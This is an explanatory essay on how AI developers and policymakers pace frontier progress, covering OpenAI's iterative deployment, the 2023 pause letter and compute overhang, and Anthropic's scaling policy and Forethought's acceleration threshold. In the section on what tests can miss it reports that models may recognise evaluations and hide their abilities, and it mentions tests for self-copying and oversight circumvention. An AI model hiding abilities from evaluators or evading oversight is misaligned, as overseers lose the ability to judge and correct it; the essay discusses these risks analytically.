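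The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He wrote that OpenAI's argument, taken at its word, supports releasing a model and then waiting to release another until society has adapted and researchers have learned what they can. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Altman now agrees that adaptation takes time, but *Our principles* does not give a minimum interval between releases.

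### Harm that comes before the lesson

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. That may be tolerable for spam, since a company can tighten its filters the next week. It is much less tolerable for Altman's own example, a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. Withdrawing the model would not stop an epidemic, and the developer could not withdraw it if the weights were public.

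OpenAI's answer is to release dangerous models differently or hold them back. The 2025 text mentions restricting a model to trusted users or a controlled setting, or releasing tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. This largely answers Chaudhry's objection, provided that tests before release detect the danger. For the worst harms, OpenAI therefore relies on testing and restricted access instead of learning from public use. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

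### Money and competition

A release can also speed up AI development. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a starting gun that set off a huge increase in AI use, interest and spending, and gave OpenAI much more capital. Rivals can learn from a released model by distilling or reverse-engineering it. These effects can occur whether or not capability rises smoothly.

Alexander argued that even harmless chatbots use up time that safety researchers need. Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved its expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which left those researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted. It is also hard to tell how much of the change came from releases and how much from the research behind them.

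He also worked out how OpenAI might defend moving fast:

- Safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. A careful company should therefore build up a lead now and slow down later, when the extra time is worth more.
- If people find the efficient algorithms now, fewer easy gains will be left for a dangerous AI to exploit. Further progress will then depend on computing power, which grows slowly and visibly.
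- Faster progress now might lengthen the interval between the first frightening accident and the arrival of extremely dangerous models, leaving more time for governments and companies to respond.

Alexander doubted all of this. Rivals had caught up with OpenAI within months, safety researchers told him they already had plenty to study, and every version of the plan depended on companies and governments behaving well later. An accident did help change OpenAI's behaviour in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, OpenAI cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one of two developments that highlighted the growing risks. But nobody can yet tell whether the earlier rush lengthened the time between such incidents and much worse ones.

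Commercial pressure also affects how a company applies its own policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning through release suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. The Decoder also reported that when OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, the company kept the option of adjusting its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk did not increase.

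### Pacing releases does not pace development

Releasing models more often narrows the gap between a company's best internal model and what the public has, but release frequency does not affect how fast the internal models improve.

OpenAI had the full GPT-2 model in February 2019. For nine months, the staged release limited what the public could use, but not what OpenAI could do with the model or train next. A staged release matters less for safety if the main danger comes from a company's internal use of AI, for example to speed up research on the next model. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models that happen out of public view. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum testing period before a company may use a new model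 internally.

OpenAI has never claimed that its release policy would control the speed of development. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to get outside review before training new systems and agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. It also expected that developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, but it did not say when any of this should happen.

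### What OpenAI's 2026 documents require

Altman still considers iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out, but says it is not the company's only safety strategy. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

OpenAI's rules now cover some models that it has not released. The *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mainly covers models that people outside the company can use. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

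In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before releasing it. Later that month, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By then OpenAI had paused some of its training.

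OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When staff use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. Protection against misuse by the public becomes a main concern only at external deployment, as it was for GPT-2 in 2019.

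## The 2023 pause proposal and the risk of a leap when a limit is lifted

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all key developers. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

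During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit companies' compliance, and other AI research could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for safety research. It quoted OpenAI's suggestion from a month earlier that developers might at some point limit the growth of training compute, and said that point had arrived.

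Nobody can know exactly how powerful a model will be before training it. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested using training compute as a stand-in, so that the pause could cover all runs above a threshold. It also admitted that the measures it wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped a pause would help build the political will for them.

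More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found work on advanced AI "still charging ahead" six months later, and *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that companies and consumers had instead adopted the technology faster. OpenAI might have given up little by agreeing to pause, because Altman said in April 2023 that it was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time" (Gizmodo).

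Politicians responded more than the companies did. By September the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were attracting attention anyway. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no new laws had passed. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter had damaged its organisers' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

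### How a freeze can lead to a leap

During a freeze on training runs, manufacturers continue to design better chips, companies continue to build data centres, and researchers continue to find methods that need less compute. When the freeze ends, a company can use all these improvements in its next run. A limit meant to keep progress gradual could therefore lead to a larger step in capability than any it prevented.

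Suppose the compute available for a single training run grows fourfold a year, and a government freezes the size of runs for two years. By the end of the freeze, companies could do runs 16 times as large as the limit allows. If the government lifts the freeze at once, the next model can use 16 times as much compute as the last. The government could instead replace the freeze with a cap that doubles each quarter, or rises 16-fold a year. Since the available compute is still growing fourfold a year, the gap between it and the cap shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes after two years.

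| Time since the freeze began | Compute available for one run | Largest run if the freeze ends at once | Largest run under the rising cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 2 years | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 years 3 months | 23 | 23 | 2 |
| 3 years | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 years | 256 | 256 | 256 |

The rising cap replaces one 16-fold step with twofold steps each quarter. Compute would still grow faster than normal during the two years it takes to close the gap, because it grew only about 1.4-fold a quarter before the freeze. A cap that rose eightfold a year would be gentler, at about 1.7-fold a quarter, but would take four years to close the gap. A cap that rose only fourfold a year would never close it.

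At the same growth rate, a six-month pause would have allowed only a twofold jump, and developers have often taken larger steps than that between models. The objection is therefore weak against the shortest pause the letter asked for, but much stronger against the longer pause that might have followed, given how long the institute expected its other measures to take.

The effect of better algorithms depends on how the government words the limit. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, two years bring an eightfold gain. Under a limit on training compute, companies could use that gain as it came, so their models would keep improving within the limit. A literal ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would stop companies from using it to build more powerful models. The gain would accumulate alongside the 16-fold gain from hardware, and lifting the ban would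 permit a 128-fold (16 × 8) leap in effective compute.

### What a leap depends on

*Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, argues that a limit on training compute leads to a leap only under two conditions. First, the limit must end suddenly, or companies must find a way around it. Second, progress must be able to mostly or fully catch up with where it would have been without the limit.

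A limit might end suddenly because it has a fixed expiry date, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone designing a ceiling to plan what comes after it, and prefers audits of training runs or a ceiling that rises gradually.

It is less clear how far companies could catch up. In one simple model, progress follows an underlying curve, and a company returns to it as soon as the limit ends. In another, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year freeze leaves AI permanently two years behind. AI Impacts expects the result to fall somewhere between the two. It would help to know how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same amount of compute would have been. If it would have been nearly as good, progress depends mainly on compute and catching up is easy.

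Several things make catching up harder. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next, so a company would do better on a run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Some algorithms also work only at large scale. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a June 2026 proposal by felipecalerof, gives the example of reasoning training, which would not have achieved much on a model the size of GPT-2 however many experiments researchers ran. After the freeze, researchers would still have to run the experiments they could not run during it.

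A freeze might slow chip production too. AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, and manufacturers improve partly through practice and economies of scale, so weaker demand over several years would leave less new hardware to exploit. But a freeze on large training runs alone might hardly reduce demand, because companies would still want chips for experiments and for serving customers. felipecalerof cites an estimate that final training runs use only about a tenth of all research and development compute, but cautions that it covers one company in one year.

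Investors might leave as well. Less progress would reduce revenue, leaving less money for the next training run. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* adds that a ban dispels the hype that new technologies depend on. Investors could return quickly after the ban, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer. This effect would probably be weaker for companies that can support themselves by selling their existing models.

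### The search for historical examples

If overhang were common, there should be other technologies that stalled because of a law or a war and then leapt forward. AI Impacts looked for such cases in several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 of its own case studies, and found no good example.

The nearest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Nobody broke the record with a jet-powered car until 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend. But few people spent much money on the record, and someone might have built a jet car sooner if more had been at stake. Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, because progress stalled and then returned to trend.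 However, it stalled because the next design needed three technical changes at once, not because of an outside limit.

AI Impacts suspects that leaps are rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. Its example is recombinant DNA experiments, which scientists halted in 1974 over safety concerns. After the Asilomar conference the next year, they replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still stricter than they were before the halt. The Future of Life Institute had cited the same conference as a precedent for its proposed pause.

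The search is a good reason not to treat a leap as the default outcome. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if someone froze AI training and then lifted the freeze completely, because so few technologies have gone through that. An agreement among companies could also end much faster than a law, since one company leaving might break it.

### The case for moving fast early

Some people conclude from the overhang problem that it is safer to develop AI quickly at first. OpenAI took this view in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a month before the open letter. It wrote that many of its staff thought the safest combination was short timelines (AGI arriving soon) and a slow takeoff, meaning a slow advance from the first AGI to much more capable successors. In its fuller form, the argument has three premises:

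1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one, because people can study each model and use it to help make the next one safe.
2. A slow takeoff is more likely if AGI arrives soon, because less unused compute will have built up and because a small number of developers can coordinate more easily.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on models close to the dangerous ones and governments can see what they need to regulate.

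If all three are true, it can be worth giving up some time now to gain time later. A long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be even better, but supporters of this argument think a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely.

Few people on either side reject the first premise, but they disagree about how much it matters. AI Impacts asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than two idle years followed by the same progress all at once. Gradual progress also has a drawback, since it gives more companies time to reach the frontier, and each could make a serious mistake.

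The second premise is the most doubtful. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes a "ramp-up" phase, when the largest runs grow because companies spend more and chips improve, from a later phase, when spending has reached its limit and runs grow mainly because compute gets cheaper. If AGI arrives during the ramp-up, developers can still enlarge their runs quickly by spending more, so short timelines would mean a larger overhang then, not a smaller one. AI seems to be in the ramp-up phase now, since training compute is still growing about fivefold a year.

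OpenAI's own plans are also hard to reconcile with the argument. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that someone worried about unused compute should not want to build far more chips. One reader replied that chips will improve anyway, so banning large training runs inevitably leads to rapid catch-up growth. That is a reason to oppose a ban, but it does not justify increasing the supply of chips.

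A small compute overhang also doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff if AI models can speed up AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei reports that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. This acceleration happened without a prior freeze on training.

Whether the third premise justifies going faster depends on how much time is lost before takeoff for each month gained during it. If moving fast removes six months before takeoff and adds three months during it, each later month has to be worth more than twice as much as an earlier one. The earlier months are also certain to be lost, while developers under competitive pressure may not take the extra time when it comes.

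### When extra time is worth most

People who want to slow AI down also disagree about when to do it. Amodei objected to slowing AI in 2023 because researchers could have learned little from the models of the day, not because of overhang. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" by comparison. The acceleration in AI research and the incident involving Hugging Face then convinced him that safety work needs more time.

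OpenAI has moved in the same direction, writing in September 2026 that if companies cannot meet certain safety standards without slowing capability growth, the standards should come first. *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, from The Next Web, covers the same shift. Anyone who accepted the 2023 argument for moving fast early should welcome this shift, because the argument works only if developers slow down when the valuable period arrives.

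Amodei's account is persuasive for experiments on models, but the letter also called for using the pause for other work. Regulators can learn to track large computing clusters, and auditors can set up a profession, without a dangerous model to study. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said in September 2023 that "the steering wheel and brakes" for AI did not yet exist. Three years later, Amodei's plan begins by placing outside evaluators inside companies to verify pacing commitments. He adds that some of the coordination among companies is legally difficult and needs government help. Work on these arrangements in 2023 might have made it easier to slow down in 2026, although it didn't require a halt in training.

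felipecalerof describes the valuable period as a "critical window", in which models are advanced enough to make preparation productive but are not yet seriously dangerous. A six-month pause before the window mostly postpones it. If rapid catch-up growth then coincides with the window, people have slightly less time in it than they would have had without the pause. To gain time there, a slowdown has to last until AI has passed through it.

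Nobody knows exactly where such a window begins, which is one reason to prefer a brake that governments can adjust. Staying in the window is also risky, because thieves have more time to steal a model's weights and more developers can catch up. felipecalerof would still choose a complete pause if harm were likely to appear abruptly, if there were no warning signs, or if preparation would take too long even with slow progress.

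How long a delay should last depends on how quickly it reduces the risk. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, discusses a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom that considers only people alive today. Safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might greatly extend their lives, and some of them die each year it is delayed. Bostrom concludes that even an ideal slowdown should generally last a few years at most.

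Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and accepts a longer delay. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that civilisation faces a yearly risk of about 0.1% from existential threats other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could keep achieving that for years, though perhaps not for decades.

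### Rising caps and taxes on research compute

A limit that rises from the start leaves less room for a leap than a freeze does. In the earlier example, a cap that doubled each year would reach 4 after two years, when companies could do runs of size 16. Lifting it would permit a fourfold jump instead of a 16-fold one. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI similarly suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. But capability is hard to measure on a consistent scale, so felipecalerof would limit compute instead.

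The proposal combines three restrictions:

- A hard cap limits how much compute each company may use for research and development in a year. This slows the search for better algorithms, which a limit on training runs alone does not control.
- Below the cap, a tax takes a rising share as a company uses more research compute. It starts above a threshold, so small companies don't pay it.
- A separate cap on single training runs prevents a company from putting its whole research allowance into one enormous model.

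Regulators could adjust all three as evidence came in, and could raise a company's research cap if the company produced an approved safety case. This would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety research.

A cap fixes the quantity of compute, which is useful if harm might begin abruptly above some level. A tax fixes the price and lets companies choose the quantity, which suits harms that grow steadily. A tax also removes some of the potential for a leap when the restriction is lifted, because companies will pay more for compute as better algorithms make it more productive. For the same reason, the tax restrains them less over time unless the government raises the rate.

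Research compute is harder to police than a single large run, because companies spread it over many experiments. A company could label some of it as customer use or divide itself into several firms. Generating training data with a model and some other activities are also hard to classify. A government could check the totals by subtracting customer use from all the compute a company owns, but only if the company reports customer use honestly. If the cap restricts only the largest developers, smaller ones can catch up.

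A limit also becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a forbidden model. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause leaves researchers with less compute for experiments, but automated research could speed it up again. A limit on training compute may therefore have to become stricter over time to hold capability at the same level, even though a stricter limit leaves more hardware unused.

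Carlsmith prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to earn permission to continue. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause after which the race resumes as before. Under his approach, the limits would not all end on the same date, so a sudden leap is less likely. However, somebody would have to decide, at every level, how much evidence of safety is enough.

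## Anthropic's rule of testing at fixed steps of scale

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of training more capable models only if it tested them at set intervals and had safeguards ready for what the tests found. This approach is called staged scaling. It limits how far capability can rise between rounds of tests, but a company that tests quickly can still move as fast as it likes.

### The 2023 rule

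Anthropic (2023) modelled its policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to tighten its security before training such a model.

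The rule required Anthropic to test for these abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable without another large run. Anthropic designed the tests to give an early warning, and aimed for a safety margin of sixfold effective compute between the warning and the danger.

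The margin had to be larger than the step between tests. Suppose models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. A sixfold margin puts the warning at 100 units, so a model tested at 99 shows no warning sign. The next test comes at 396 units, where the model triggers the warning but is still a third below the danger level. With a threefold margin, the warning would come at 200 units, and a model that passed at 199 could reach 796, well above the danger level, before anyone tested it again.

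If a model triggered the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write new tests and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

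### A fixed step takes less and less time

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor *k* is:

months = 12 × log *k* / log *g*

A fourfold step takes about seven months at tenfold growth a year, and less than four months at hundredfold growth. The last column of the table shows the time left for testing under Anthropic's 2023 numbers if a model triggers the warning as late as possible. The model can then grow only 1.5-fold (6 ÷ 4) before it reaches the danger level.

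| Growth in effective compute per year | Twofold step | Fourfold step | Sixfold step | Remaining 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 30-fold | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 100-fold | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 1.1 months |

As progress speeds up, a company that follows the rule must therefore either test faster or stop training while it tests. Good tests for dangerous abilities can take weeks, so at a growth rate of a hundredfold a year, the company would probably have to stop training. That would slow progress when it was fastest, which makes a fixed step attractive to anyone who wants gradual growth.

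Google DeepMind chose a longer step than Anthropic. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. DeepMind would need a safety margin of more than sixfold to be sure of a warning in time.

### Forecasting a large run from small ones

A margin measured in compute is useful only if developers know roughly how capability rises with compute. The quantity they forecast best is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. As training compute *C* grows, loss falls along a smooth curve:

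loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *c* is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and developers estimate all three constants from small runs. For example, suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 above the floor. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the gap by a fifth, so a run with 10,000 units should be about 0.41 above the floor.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of its own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from part of a programming test, using models trained with up to a thousandth of the compute. But it said some abilities remained hard to predict, such as the one tested by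 Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 did very well.

Loss is an average over a lot of text, so a dangerous skill may barely affect it. Caputo writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that loss correlates reasonably well with performance on many practical tasks, but models occasionally show abilities nobody predicted from their training. Strict scoring explains some of these surprises, but not all.

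Caputo's larger concern is that companies now get much of their improvement from reasoning methods applied after pretraining. Curves fitted to pretraining runs are of little use for predicting those gains. Laws that use training compute to decide which models to cover have the same problem, including the European Union's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Caputo also reported signs in early 2025 that pretraining was reaching its limits. Training compute has kept growing since, but the concern about reasoning methods doesn't depend on pretraining reaching its limits.

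Forecasting for safety has therefore become less exact. In 2023 Anthropic promised to write an internal forecast before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. Since then the company has relied more on judgements about the pace of progress across several models. Outsiders can hardly check these judgements, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's assessment, saying it could help other developers go faster.

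Small runs can also show that a new algorithm is about to cause a jump. Suppose a company tries a new method with 1% of the compute it used for its best model, and the result matches what the old method would have achieved with 10%. The new method seems to multiply effective compute by ten, so a full-sized run would be a tenfold step with no increase in training compute. The company could instead do a run with 40% of the best model's compute, which would keep the step to fourfold. It could also test at shorter intervals as a run approaches the frontier. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned testing at every doubling of effective compute as a possibility for higher safety levels.

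A surprisingly good result in a small run is a strong reason to stop, but an ordinary result is much weaker evidence that the large run will also be ordinary. This is because some methods work only at scale, as reasoning training did, and practical abilities can appear later in training than the improvement in loss.

### From fixed steps to periodic reports

Anthropic first loosened the rule in October 2024. It kept the fourfold step but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated improvements made after training. It also dropped the sixfold margin and would instead argue that a model was far enough from the danger threshold.

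At the same time, Anthropic published a list of its failures to meet the original rule. It had finished its latest tests three days late, some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that none of this was dangerous, because its models were still well short of the thresholds. It said that the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test more often but less thoroughly, and that the science was not mature enough to justify a precise margin.

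The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to go ahead if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Without a number for that margin, outsiders could not tell whether a model was too close.

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. On 2 December, its policy page still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no fixed steps of effective compute. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally.

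| Version | When an assessment is due | Safety margin | If safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold effective compute | Pause training |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Every fourfold increase, or six months of improvements after training | "Sufficiently far" from the threshold | Act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels |
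| 3.4 (July 2026) | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that pose significantly more risk | No set margin | Delay in certain competitive situations, and otherwise consider a pause |

If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, it would grow tenfold in the six months that can pass between two reports. The extra analyses partly fill this gap. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, whereas a fourfold increase in effective compute would have required a test regardless of anyone's opinion of the model.

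Anthropic says it rewrote the rule because the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delaying development if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It also commits to delaying if all competitors with such models have strong safety arguments and it needs time to match them. Neither condition is likely to hold while several companies have similarly capable models and their safety work varies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is a much weaker promise than its 2023 one.

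### Making the pace itself a threshold

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed a rule that applies directly to the speed of progress. Its *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which it describes as a rough research note, treats a model as very dangerous if it could triple the pace of a company's software progress compared with 2020–23.

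If better algorithms used to halve the compute needed for a given result every 12 months, they would now do so every four months. Three halvings in a year would have the same effect as having eight times as much hardware. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without any increase in training compute, but starting from a far more capable model. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning would add further gains.

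A company that waited until its progress had tripled would have little time left to react, so Forethought recommends a pause at either of two earlier signs, unless strong protections are already in place:

- The company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, and AI is plausibly the reason. If AI is very likely the reason, one year's worth in six months is enough. The company should measure its progress every two months.
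- A new model can do many AI research tasks on its own. This sign is for a sudden acceleration that would leave no time between a doubling and a tripling. For example, a company might choose ten tasks and argue that a model that cannot do five of them could not triple the pace.

The protections include security against theft by states, outside approval of decisions to advance quickly, and a speed limit. To set the limit, the company would work out how fast it could improve its models without outpacing its safety procedures, and commit not to go faster. Forethought would allow an exception if the company would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. Anthropic's current policy has the same weakness.

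Anthropic has a similar threshold, but it counts progress from compute as well as software. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research. In the second case, automation must plausibly explain much of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, from threefold growth in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

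In that example, Anthropic's doubling is the same as Forethought's tripling. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for effective compute to grow 81-fold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. Forethought would have recommended a pause earlier, when algorithms were improving ninefold a year and effective compute was growing 27-fold.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

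In August 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

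In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, in a separate assessment, tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR's estimate of the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

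Anthropic then announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

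The policy calls for stronger security, closer monitoring of internal AI development and outside review, but it requires a delay only in the competitive situations described above, so the announcement did not oblige Anthropic to stop. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a separate policy framework on the speed of AI research.

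### What the tests can miss

A well-timed test is little help if it underestimates the model's abilities. Developers have to work hard to get a model's best performance, for example by letting it reason at length or make several attempts, and some of Anthropic's early tests allowed neither. Tests can also become too easy. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, so they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

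Anthropic has therefore had to rely more on staff opinion. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. That month's Risk Report drew partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low.

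The rule also handles gains made after training poorly. The 2023 policy addressed them with the three-month interval and by counting a model as level 3 if extra work costing less than 1% of its training cost could make it dangerous. Both measures were based on the assumption that such gains would be small or slow. The setup changes that raised scores so much on ARC-AGI-3 cost almost nothing and could have been made the day after a test.

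A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a misaligned model at level 4 might hide its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. More frequent tests don't solve the problem of hidden abilities, since a model can hide an ability every time. Researchers need other evidence, such as signs of what the model is computing internally or records of how it behaves in real work.

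Finally, Anthropic can change the rule it has to follow. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic publishes each change. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures are strict enough. Some of the changes have strengthened oversight. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report. The effect of the July revision is less clear. It specified that the research threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define. An outside regulator might have chosen the same definition, but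 Anthropic has a commercial interest in where the threshold is set and a regulator would not.

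## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Tests sometimes show that a model is more capable than its developer was prepared for. By then the capability increase has already happened inside the company, but the developer can still decide who else gets the model and when. Anthropic faced this decision in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had become unusually good at finding software flaws and building exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of them.

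On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, calls this differential access.

### Access for defenders first

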